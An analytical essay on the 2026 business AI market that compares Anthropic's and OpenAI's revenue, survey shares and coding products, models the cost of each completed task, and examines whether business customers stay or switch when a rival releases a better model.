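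Cursor has since become part of a model provider. In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and completed the purchase in August. Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model the two companies trained together (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor had also announced a much larger model that they would train from scratch with ten times as much computing. The Cursor editor took the name Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

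The price SpaceX was prepared to pay supports the idea that firms close to the user capture much of the value. But the plan to train a model from scratch is evidence against models being interchangeable, because a company that expected to rent an equally good model cheaply for years would have little reason to spend so much on its own.

Switching to another model is easy only while its owner is willing to sell access, and Cursor had reason to doubt that it could rely on that. In August OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It later extended the deadline without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, still offers models from Anthropic and Google, but either company could also decide to end its access.

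Chinese open-weight models also carry a political risk. Anysphere told two US House committees that it planned to explore phasing them out, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). A US company that avoids Chinese models faces a lag almost twice as long. Amazon's Ergo, the best American alternative on Raschka's list, was 177 days behind on 3 December, compared with 93 for Kimi.

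### Paying for finished work

Rolfes's answer to the interchangeability argument is that businesses want finished tasks, and a cheap model that fails often can be an expensive way to get them. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Let *c* be the price of the tokens for one attempt and *F* the cost of a failure, mostly staff time. The average cost of a completed task is then

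(*c* + *F*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

Rolfes uses a task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, and sets *F* at $17, about the cost of ten minutes of an employee's time. At current list prices, one attempt costs 96 cents on Fable 5.2 and 24 cents on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The success rates below are assumptions.

| Fable succeeds | Kimi succeeds | Cost of a failure | Fable, per completed task | Kimi, per completed task |
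|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | $17 | $2.96 | $5.99 |
| 90% | 75% | Nothing | $1.07 | $0.32 |
| 90% | 88% | $17 | $2.96 | $2.59 |

In the top row, Kimi costs twice as much per completed task as the other model, although its price is only a quarter as high. Kimi fails once for every three successes, which adds $5.67 of staff time to each completed task, on top of 32 cents for tokens. If failures cost nothing, Kimi would be more than two-thirds cheaper. At these success rates, the two models cost the same when a failure costs $3.36, or about two minutes of the employee's time.

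The result is very sensitive to the gap in reliability. If each failure costs $17, Kimi becomes the cheaper choice once it succeeds more than 86.4% of the time, less than four points below Fable's success rate. Rolfes's argument therefore depends mostly on the assumed gap of 15 points. Kimi's near-tie with Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench suggests that the real gap is small on some coding tasks, though its 13th place on Agent Arena suggests a larger gap elsewhere.

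Rolfes also counts the cost of staff time only when a model fails, but a lawyer has to read every draft. If each reading takes ten minutes and failures add no other cost, a completed task costs $19.96 with Fable and $22.99 with Kimi. Fable is still cheaper, but by only 13%, and token prices hardly affect either total.

The formula treats each attempt as independent. Rolfes notes that a model that misreads a task will tend to misread it again, so retries with a cheap model may succeed less often than the table implies. A customer can avoid this by sending the tasks Kimi fails to Fable. If automatic tests catch those failures for free, a completed task costs 24 cents plus a quarter of $1.07, or about 51 cents, which is less than half the cost of using Fable for everything.

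For most office staff, the possible saving is small. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each Claude Enterprise user who does not write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A model at half the price would save at most $37.50, which pays for about 22 minutes of an employee's time at Rolfes's rate, so the employer loses money if the cheaper model wastes half an hour a month.

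Anthropic competes on the cost of finished work too. It says in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A rival that undercuts one Claude model may therefore lose some of its price advantage to a newer one by the time customers have tested the rival's model.

Interconnects expects closed models to keep opening up more valuable tasks while open-weight models take over those that have become routine. Its mid-2026 forecast predicts that open-weight models will gain most in repetitive automation, where a company runs the same kind of job thousands of times and can measure how often each model fails. Much of programming fits that description. The tests that made coding agents easy to sell also let companies easily find out when a model at a quarter of the price is good enough.

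## Who leads in revenue and in share of business customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of what businesses spent on using AI in September 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. This suggests that businesses don't yet treat models as interchangeable, because if they did, their spending would probably be spreading across more providers.

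Anthropic and OpenAI each have supporters who call it the leader in business AI. These supporters often cite different measures, and some of their figures are a year old.

### Run rates since 2024

At the start of 2024, Anthropic had far less revenue than OpenAI. Patience reports that Anthropic's run rate was $87 million that January, while OpenAI's had reached $1 billion during 2023, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

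| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1 billion | At most $6.5 billion |
| August 2025 | — | $13 billion |
| December 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | — |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | — |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | — |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | — |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | — |
| Late August 2026 | — | Over $40 billion |
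| End of September 2026 | — | About $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | — |
| End of November 2026 | — | Roughly $50 billion |

OpenAI's two December figures are estimates, calculated by subtraction. You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026, after it more than quadrupled in 2025. Subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. The same calculation for a year earlier leaves at most $6.5 billion.

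Anthropic probably passed OpenAI in revenue in about April 2026. It recognised $4.73 billion in the first quarter, a little less than the $5.25 billion OpenAI would earn in a quarter at its December run rate. In the second quarter, Anthropic recognised $11.6 billion and OpenAI had about $6.7 billion. By early December, Anthropic had been ahead for about eight months, after trailing throughout 2024 and 2025.

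For a few weeks in the autumn, OpenAI seemed to have almost caught up. Press reports put its run rate at about $68 billion, but in early October the *Financial Times* corrected the figure to $50 billion and blamed a miscalculation, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% on the news. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, gives an account less favorable to OpenAI, saying that $50 billion was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before.

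Recognised revenue fits the lower number much better. OpenAI's revenue averaged $2.23 billion a month in the second quarter and $3.33 billion in the third, an increase of about 14% a month. At that pace, September revenue would have been about $3.8 billion, or a run rate of $46 billion. A run rate of $68 billion would have required $5.7 billion in one month.

### The third quarter on like terms

Anthropic recognised $16.956 billion in revenue from July to September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus had described the quarter's revenue as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, which implies revenue of about $197 million for the earlier quarter.

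The figure is unaudited, but Anthropic put it in a filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's figure of about $10 billion is less well supported. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on one person who knew what the company had told investors. Such leaks can be accurate. Wheatley's mid-October article gave $16.8 billion for Anthropic, within 1% of the later filing. But the $68 billion run rate was wrong by more than a third. OpenAI has put off any share listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so it may be some time before firmer figures are public.

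Anthropic's reported revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) cautions that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud partners, close to the 48% in the first half of the year.

If Anthropic counted only 20 cents of each dollar sold that way, as OpenAI did under its old terms with Microsoft, its revenue would be

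16.96 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = $10.2 billion

If it instead deducted a partner's fee of 20 cents and counted the other 80, it would be

16.96 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = $15.3 billion

| Illustrative treatment of Anthropic's cloud sales | Anthropic's third quarter | Lead over OpenAI's $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Count the full price, as reported | $16.96 billion | 70% |
| Deduct a 16% fee | $15.6 billion | 56% |
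| Deduct a 20% fee | $15.3 billion | 53% |
| Count only 20% | $10.2 billion | 2% |

Cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, so Anthropic's accounts would look like the second row if it switched to net reporting. For the two companies to tie, the cloud providers would have to keep 82 cents. Anthropic's lead in the last row is within the rounding of OpenAI's figure, but that row assumes Anthropic had signed OpenAI's old contract, in which case its computing bill would also have been much smaller.

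The opposite correction would credit OpenAI with all of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models. To close the gap, those sales would have to exceed what OpenAI already counts by about $7 billion a quarter, or more than a fifth of Azure's total revenue. That would be a lot, though not impossible.

Anthropic's lead is wider in business revenue alone. If enterprise clients still supplied 80% of its revenue, as Patience estimated in June, they paid it about $13.6 billion in the third quarter. The estimate given earlier puts OpenAI's business revenue at about $4.9 billion. Even under the assumptions least favorable to Anthropic, that every cloud sale went to a business and only 20 cents of each dollar from those sales counts, its business revenue was $6.8 billion. Landymore reports that OpenAI's president said in November that enterprises now supplied most of the company's revenue. If "most" meant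 60%, OpenAI's business revenue would be $6 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

OpenAI is ahead in consumer revenue, with $5.1 billion from subscribers and advertisers. The remaining 20% of Anthropic's revenue comes to $3.4 billion.

### How one provider can lead in customers and another in spending

Some surveys of business customers measure each provider's share of dollars spent, while others measure its share of customers. Share of customers gives every paying firm the same weight, so a bakery with one subscription counts as much as a bank. The five firms below are invented.

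| Firm | Monthly payment to provider A | Monthly payment to provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | $200 | $0 |
| Estate agent | $300 | $0 |
| Law office | $500 | $0 |
| Insurer | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Software company | $0 | $90,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,000** | **$95,000** |
| **Share of customers** | **80%** | **40%** |
| **Share of spending** | **5%** | **95%** |

The customer shares add up to more than 100% because the insurer pays both providers. Provider A has twice as many customers as the other provider but about a nineteenth of the revenue. If the software company switched to A, A's share of spending would rise from 5% to 95%, while its share of customers would rise only from 80% to 100%.

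Some surveys measure usage, which differs from spending when models have different prices. Open-weight models processed 19% of the tokens that US businesses used in September 2026 but accounted for 4% of the spending, according to Menlo figures reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. This price gap explains the whole difference, since 19% of tokens at $0.13 and 81% at $0.70 would give open-weight models 4.2% of spending.

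### Menlo's estimates of spending

Menlo Ventures has the longest series on what businesses spend on model APIs. Most of the earlier figures come from the firm's December 2025 report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's share for 2024 comes from the previous report, as quoted by Willison (2024), and the mid-2025 row comes from an interim update (Menlo Ventures, 2025).

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Unit | People surveyed |
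|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | Spending | — |
| 2024 | 24% | 34% | — | Spending or "market share" | — |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | Usage | 150 |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Spending | About 500 |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Spending | Nearly 400 |

The mid-2025 row isn't comparable with the rows next to it. It measures how much work businesses gave each model, and Menlo surveyed technical leaders at start-ups as well as at firms with 5,000 or more employees. Part of the apparent rise from 32% to 40% could come from changes in what was measured and who was surveyed.

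Even the "spending" rows don't measure spending directly. In 2025, Menlo asked managers what share of their AI work ran on each model, gave more weight to the larger users, and checked the result against published finances. If Claude costs more than the average model, this method will tend to understate Anthropic's share of spending, unless the check against finances corrects this. Morning Consult, a polling company, ran the 2026 survey between 8 and 26 September and questioned only US managers, as 岳 notes.

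The API is also only part of what the two companies sell. When Menlo sized this market in mid-2025, it left out ChatGPT, Claude Code and the Claude apps that companies buy for their staff. If Menlo still excludes these products, the 55% omits Claude Code, which did the most to build Anthropic's reputation with businesses, and ChatGPT seats, which are probably OpenAI's strongest business product by number of users.

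Menlo discloses its stake in Anthropic, and its website congratulated the company on the share sale "from your partners", so it is useful to have a rough check on the 55% from the companies' revenue. By Menlo's 2026 shares, Anthropic receives about $1.80 for every dollar that goes to OpenAI. By the third-quarter estimates above, it earns about $2.80 of business revenue for every dollar OpenAI earns, or $1.40 if cloud sales are treated in the way least favorable to Anthropic. These estimates cover more than the API, so they can't confirm Menlo's figure, but they don't suggest that Menlo has overstated Anthropic's share.

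The table also contradicts a common account in which Anthropic grows by taking business from OpenAI. That was true up to 2025. In the following year Anthropic gained 15 percentage points and OpenAI gained 4. Google lost 12, and all the smaller providers together fell from 12% to 5%. (Google's traffic doubled during 2026, so its sales may well have risen. In a market growing this fast, a provider can sell more and still lose share.)

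### The a16z survey of large companies

In a survey of companies, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*) put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. They found that 78% of the companies had OpenAI's models in production, rather than just on trial, while 44% had Anthropic's. All three work at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

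Within two months of each other, an investor in Anthropic and an investor in OpenAI each found the company it had invested in ahead. The choice of sample is enough to explain the disagreement, so the investments need not have caused it. Wang and colleagues disclose their investment near the start of the article. They also compare their results with the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, where about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic.

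The a16z survey covered 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, with at least $500 million in revenue each. A research vendor picked the executives from its database rather than at random, and required that their companies already used AI. The survey left out AI coding start-ups, which buy huge numbers of tokens, often from Anthropic. Menlo's mid-2025 survey included start-ups, and its December estimate gave weight to them.

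The survey missed most of Anthropic's revenue, judging by its own numbers. The executives expected their companies to spend an average of $11.6 million each on models in 2026. They expected 53% of that to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Anthropic's share would be about $2.1 million per company. If all 2,000 companies on the list spent as much, Anthropic would receive $4.2 billion in a year, but it earned about $33 billion from all its customers in the first nine months of 2026. The executives could therefore have been right about their own companies even if Anthropic led the whole market by a wide margin.

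They were probably wrong, because the survey is also old. Wang and colleagues published it on 30 January 2026, and its adoption figures end in December 2025, according to EMARKETER. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at that time and has since grown ninefold, so the 56% figure describes the market before most of Anthropic's growth.

OpenAI also leads in a newer survey, though for a narrower kind of purchase. In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to build and coordinate their own agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that of the 162 companies that named one, 53 chose OpenAI (33%), 39 chose Google (24%) and 18 chose Anthropic (11%). Among companies that had OpenAI's tools, 69% made them their main platform, compared with 38% of those that had Anthropic's.

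This figure counts companies by the tools they build with, not the products they buy. A bank that pays for Claude Code for 500 programmers and has built one customer-service agent with OpenAI's tools would count for OpenAI. Still, a difference of 53 to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that Anthropic's success with programmers may not carry over to every other use of agents.

### Ramp's payment records

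Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, can see what its customers paid, so its data don't depend on what managers remember and choose to tell, as surveys do. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) gives Ramp's figures for May and July 2026, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives those for October. The September shares can be calculated from the October figures.

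| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% | 2 points |
| July | Almost 44% | About 40% | About 4 points |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 points |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 points |

Anthropic has narrowly led in share of business customers since the spring. In October, xAI, which makes the Grok models and which Ramp lists as SpaceXAI, grew faster than either of the two leading companies. Its share rose by 2.2 points to 6.3%.

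Most customers of either company seem to pay both. In October, 56.8% of the businesses paid for some AI product, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares added up to 85.4%. So at least 28.6% of the businesses paid both, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers and 70% of OpenAI's. With this much overlap, a four-point lead is weak evidence of which provider gets most of the customers' work.

Ramp counts a firm as a customer if it made any payment in the month, however small (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The count includes a firm with one forgotten $20 subscription but leaves out firms whose staff use only free plans and firms that pay for Claude outside Ramp. Kitson points out that many large corporations use other systems, such as American Express, and that technology firms make up a large part of Ramp's sample.

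Ramp's sample is far from typical of American business. Benaich compares Ramp's 55.9% for September with a US Census Bureau survey, for a period ending in early May, in which 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. The two measures differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Ramp's sample also seems to have grown, from more than 70,000 businesses in Kitson's account to more than 85,000 in Benaich's. A provider's share could therefore change because new businesses joined the sample, even if the existing ones changed nothing.

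Ramp's commercial interest differs from Menlo's or a16z's. The index advertises Ramp, so the company has a reason to publish striking results every month but no obvious reason to favor one model provider.

Concentrated spending is a bigger problem than any of these for working out who earns more. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from the sample, so share of customers almost entirely reflects businesses that supply the other 20%. The top 1% is about 850 of the 85,000 firms in the sample, mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. The median firm in this group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, more than 600 times the $16.32 that the median firm overall spends.

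Kharazian reports that spending on tokens grew 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic in October, but without the starting amounts we can't tell who was ahead. If the sample resembles the companies' total revenue, Anthropic's starting amount was 1.7 times OpenAI's, and its increase in dollars that month was about 40% of OpenAI's.

### Who leads in coding

Menlo estimates that Claude's share of coding was 42% in mid-2025 and 54% in December 2025, while OpenAI's was 21% both times. These shares appear to be based on the underlying model, so Claude running inside another company's editor would count toward Anthropic's share.

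By contrast, the a16z survey from nearly the same date found that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was still the most widely used coding product in large companies, although Anthropic led among models for software development. Both can be true because Copilot runs on several companies' models. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies then moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often from GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

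For 2026, Menlo switched to counting what businesses pay for coding products. It estimates the market at $34.0 billion a year as of September. Claude Code and Codex together took $24.0 billion, or about 70%, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Revenue at independent companies such as Cursor, Cognition and Lovable grew 2.9-fold to about $10 billion, some of which they pay to Anthropic and OpenAI for tokens.

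The headline of *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) describes one of the two companies as pulling "far ahead" of the other. But the article gives no separate figure for either product, so the $24 billion figure can't support that claim.

Other figures allow only a rough estimate of the split between Claude Code and Codex. On Patience's figures, Claude Code's run rate of just over $2.5 billion in February was about 18% of Anthropic's total that month. (The earlier estimate of an eighth used Anthropic's average revenue over the whole first quarter, which was higher.) If Claude Code still had an 18% share in September, when Anthropic's run rate was probably about $75 billion, it would have been bringing in about $13 billion a year. That would leave nearly $11 billion for Codex, a little over 40% of OpenAI's business revenue at the time. If Claude Code's share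 had fallen to 16%, each product would have been bringing in $12 billion.

Claude Code was slightly ahead in September on this estimate, but the lead was smaller than the likely error. Codex was gaining users very quickly in the autumn, and OpenAI says coding is a main source of its growth in business revenue. The published evidence is not strong enough to establish a current lead of two or three to one, like the one Menlo measured in 2025.

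### Claims that hold on every measure

Anthropic has gained ground with businesses on every measure that covers more than one date. Its share rose in Menlo's series from 2023 to 2026, among a16z's large companies during 2025, and in Ramp's records from May to October 2026. Its revenue grew faster than OpenAI's over the same years. The sponsors of these figures have opposite interests, so the finding that Anthropic has gained ground is about as reliable as any in the field.

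Anthropic's lead in total revenue since the second quarter of 2026 is nearly as certain. It holds under every realistic way of counting cloud sales, and the only method that reduces it to a tie assumes a contract that Anthropic doesn't have.

Anthropic leads by a wide margin in revenue from businesses. It also leads by a few percentage points in share of customers among the young, technology-heavy firms that use Ramp. But OpenAI had far more customers among the world's largest companies at the end of 2025, and repeating the a16z survey would be the best way to find out whether it still does. OpenAI also leads as a platform on which companies build their own agents.

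The evidence on Google is mixed. Menlo reports that Google's share of API spending fell by more than half in a year, while Wang and colleagues thought Google was gaining in large companies, and VentureBeat found it ahead of Anthropic as an agent platform. Google's bundles and cloud contracts may matter more to large companies than to the firms that account for most API spending.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI is catching up. Anthropic's revenue was 73% higher than OpenAI's in the second quarter and 70% higher in the third, but this three-point drop is smaller than the rounding in OpenAI's figures. In dollars, the gap widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion. Ramp's October data slightly favour OpenAI, but OpenAI's own run rate stalled at about $50 billion between the end of September and the end of November.

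## Whether business customers stay when a rival releases a better model

Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 a month on Claude, and then OpenAI releases a better model. The insurer might move nearly all its work to OpenAI, keep a few Claude seats and pay Anthropic $5,000 a month. It might use OpenAI's offer to negotiate a discount and pay Anthropic $70,000 for the same work. Or it might change nothing and keep paying $100,000. In all three cases, the insurer would appear as an Anthropic customer in Ramp's payment records.

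Most of the businesses in Ramp's sample that pay Anthropic also pay OpenAI, so they can move work between the two without closing an account. A provider's revenue depends on whether the work stays, and its advantage is durable only if it can keep the work without cutting its price to match a rival.

### What a retention rate of 900% leaves out

Anthropic's net revenue retention, which counts revenue from customers who left as zero, was about 900% at the end of September 2026, according to Sacra. A rate of 120% is good for an ordinary software company. In June, before the prospectus came out, PitchBook had estimated Anthropic's rate at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

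The rate roughly indicates where the growth came from. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September was about 13 times that of the previous twelve. If the 900% covers all customers over the same period, those who were already paying a year earlier supplied about 70% of the revenue (9/13). At PitchBook's 140%, they would have supplied only 11%.

But the rate doesn't tell us how many customers stayed. Imagine 100 customers who each paid $1 last year.

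| What the 100 customers did | Spending now | Net retention | Gross retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stayed, and each spends 9 times as much | $900 | 900% | 100% |
| 50 left, and the others spend 18 times as much | $900 | 900% | 50% |
| 90 left, and the others spend 90 times as much | $900 | 900% | 10% |
| All stayed, 99 spend the same and one spends $801 | $900 | 900% | 100% |

Gross retention counts each customer's spending only up to last year's level, so it reveals departures that growth from other customers would hide. It is the same in the top row as in the bottom row, where a single customer accounts for all the growth. Anthropic's revenue is concentrated enough that its growth probably partly resembles the bottom row.

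Both measures can also stay high while a provider loses share of a customer's spending. A company that spent $100 a month on models last year, all of it on Claude, may now spend $1,800, split evenly between Claude and GPT. Anthropic would record net retention of 900% and gross retention of 100% for this customer, although its share of the customer's spending fell by half.

Even accidental spending raises the rate if the customer was already paying a year earlier. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand, but that amount would be about 4% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

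The 900% is also measured from a very low base, since many companies were only trying out coding agents in September 2025. Their bills were much larger a year later, so the rate will probably be much lower by September 2027 even if no customers leave.

### How much revenue is under contract

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue under contract, or about two months of sales at an annual run rate of $80 billion. Beyond those contracts, many customers can cut their usage with little or no notice.

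Anthropic has pushed for multi-year deals with a minimum spend, but its contracted revenue has grown more slowly than its sales. Kahn puts contracted revenue at $10.8 billion at the end of June, which means it grew by 28% in the third quarter, while quarterly revenue grew by 47%. Contracts covered 2.8 months of sales at the end of June, based on second-quarter revenue, and 2.4 months at the end of September, based on third-quarter revenue.

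The $13.8 billion total is too low if Anthropic leaves out contracts of a year or less, as US accounting rules allow. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that enterprise customers tend to sign year-long deals. But such a deal may fix only the price of a token and the number of seats, so a customer could keep to it and still send most of its work to another provider.

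Contracts with a minimum spend can also run out early. Suppose the insurer buys tokens worth $1 million at list price for $800,000, expecting them to last a year, and uses them up in seven months. Without a new discount, it pays 25% more per token after that, and its contract doesn't stop it from moving the work to another provider. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic as taking a hard line on discounts at this point, which has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect many customers to leave, though it could also be short of computing capacity to sell.

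OpenAI and Anthropic both charged more for their new models in April 2026. By Willison's account, GPT-5.5 cost twice as much through the API as GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had changed how it divides text into tokens, so the same text used more of them. Both companies had also moved enterprise users of their coding agents from steep discounts to API prices. Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose from $30 billion in April to $47 billion in late May. Customers accepted the higher prices, but this is weak evidence of loyalty to Anthropic because OpenAI had become more expensive too.

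### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

In June a US export order forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, worldwide. Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the government over the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Fable was on sale again by July, but in the meantime a company that had built only on Fable had to find another model, even if no better one existed. So even a company that is happy with Claude has good reason to keep a second provider ready.

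OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. In late August, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in business spending. Kitson reported the same, and wrote that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, linked OpenAI's growth to the appeal of its latest products to developers. Both articles rely on Ramp's data, so they are not independent evidence.

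Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers hardly changed between July and September. Companies apparently kept their Claude accounts and gave more of their new spending to OpenAI.

Kharazian attributed Fable's slow uptake to its cost and its data storage rules, under which Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days. A law firm or hospital that has promised its clients that no supplier will store their files can't use Fable, however good the model is. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus.

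In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic loses much less revenue if they choose another of its models. At the list prices Sacra gives, a customer who switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 remains a Claude user and pays 40% as much per token, while Anthropic loses all the revenue from one who switches to GPT-5.6.

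GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. OpenAI's run rate rose from just over $40 billion in late August to about $50 billion at the end of September. Growth in Anthropic's run rate slowed from about $9 billion a month between late May and the end of July to about $5 billion a month from then until the end of October. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Astra's quality and users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and mentions claims that usage dips in the summer.

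Anthropic added more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter, even though many users disliked Anthropic's models at the time, but its share of the two companies' combined growth fell. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was probably at least $5.25 billion, its quarterly pace at the end of 2025, so its revenue grew by at most about $1.5 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's grew by $6.8 billion. In the third quarter, OpenAI added $3.3 billion and Anthropic $5.4 billion, which lowered Anthropic's share of the combined growth from at least 80% to 62%.

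Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within weeks of Astra, and OpenAI's growth stopped around the same time. Forlini reports that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion.

The *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites attributes the plateau in OpenAI's run rate partly to GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and did not recommend it over Opus 5.5 for coding, but was very impressed by its ability to operate a computer. However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, when its run rate had already been flat for about six weeks, so the model can explain only the end of the plateau. The release of Opus 5.5 fits the timing better, although Google and Moonshot also released strong models that autumn.

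Some of the plateau may come from rounding. OpenAI's recognised revenue suggests a September run rate nearer $46 billion. If so, the run rate grew by about 9% over the next two months, still far slower than the 14% growth in a single month during the summer.

OpenAI's advertising run rate rose from $1 billion at the end of August to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, so if the total really was flat, revenue from everything else was flat or slightly down. That includes consumer subscriptions, which had also stopped growing quickly. OpenAI had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September and a little over 100 million in early December. Business customers' preference for Opus 5.5 can therefore explain only part of the slowdown.

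### Where switching takes one line of code

Developers who buy models through OpenRouter can switch between them by editing one line of code, so OpenRouter's traffic gives some idea of how fast people move when switching takes almost no effort.

Sacra quotes OpenRouter's ranking for the week ending 18 August, in which GPT-5.6 Luna was third and Claude Opus 5 was ninth. By early December, OpenRouter's data showed Google's Neon gaining share within about a week of its release.

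These rankings count tokens, and OpenRouter cautions that tokens do not translate directly into requests, users or spending. Sacra cites Luna's rank as an example of OpenAI competing through steep price cuts, so OpenAI's share of spending on OpenRouter was probably lower than its share of tokens.

OpenRouter's users also differ from large companies. They are mostly developers and small software firms that pay as they go. A large company typically buys through a cloud contract, and its security team approves each supplier. Its programmers may use Claude Code or Codex on plans bought directly from the provider, and those tokens never pass through OpenRouter. The rankings are therefore a better guide to what developers think of a new model than to which providers large companies will pay next quarter.

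### Spellbook

Spellbook, the contract-review company that moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, is a larger and better documented case. More than 4,500 law firms and in-house legal teams use its software, mostly inside Microsoft Word. Spellbook deliberately multi-homes, and advertises that it draws on more than 12 language models.

In a case study published by Anthropic, Jordan Weir, a senior engineer at Spellbook, explains how the company chooses models. Weir says Anthropic had been well ahead many times in three years, so "I pushed a lot of features into the Anthropic bucket." To compare models, the team has Fable draft criteria for a good answer, which Spellbook's legal specialists review. The team then checks which other models come closest to meeting those criteria.

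In one test, a model reviews the same contract ten times with the same instructions, and the team scores how consistently it flags each problem. A model that notices a risky clause 90% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of noticing it in all ten reviews, while a model that notices it 99% of the time has a 90% chance. A lawyer could rely only on the second model, but a single review would rarely show the difference between them.

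Building such tests takes work, but once a company has them, it can quickly judge each new release and move any feature that a rival's model handles better. By building its tests, Spellbook had in effect done most of the work of switching in advance.

Anthropic then entered Spellbook's market in February 2026, when it released a legal plug-in for Cowork that could review contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) called this a warning to companies whose product was little more than a wrapper around someone else's model. By June, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described the same threat to companies in other industries that build on Claude. On 28 October, Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) announced more legal features and connections to other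 software. Forbes reported Spellbook's move in November.

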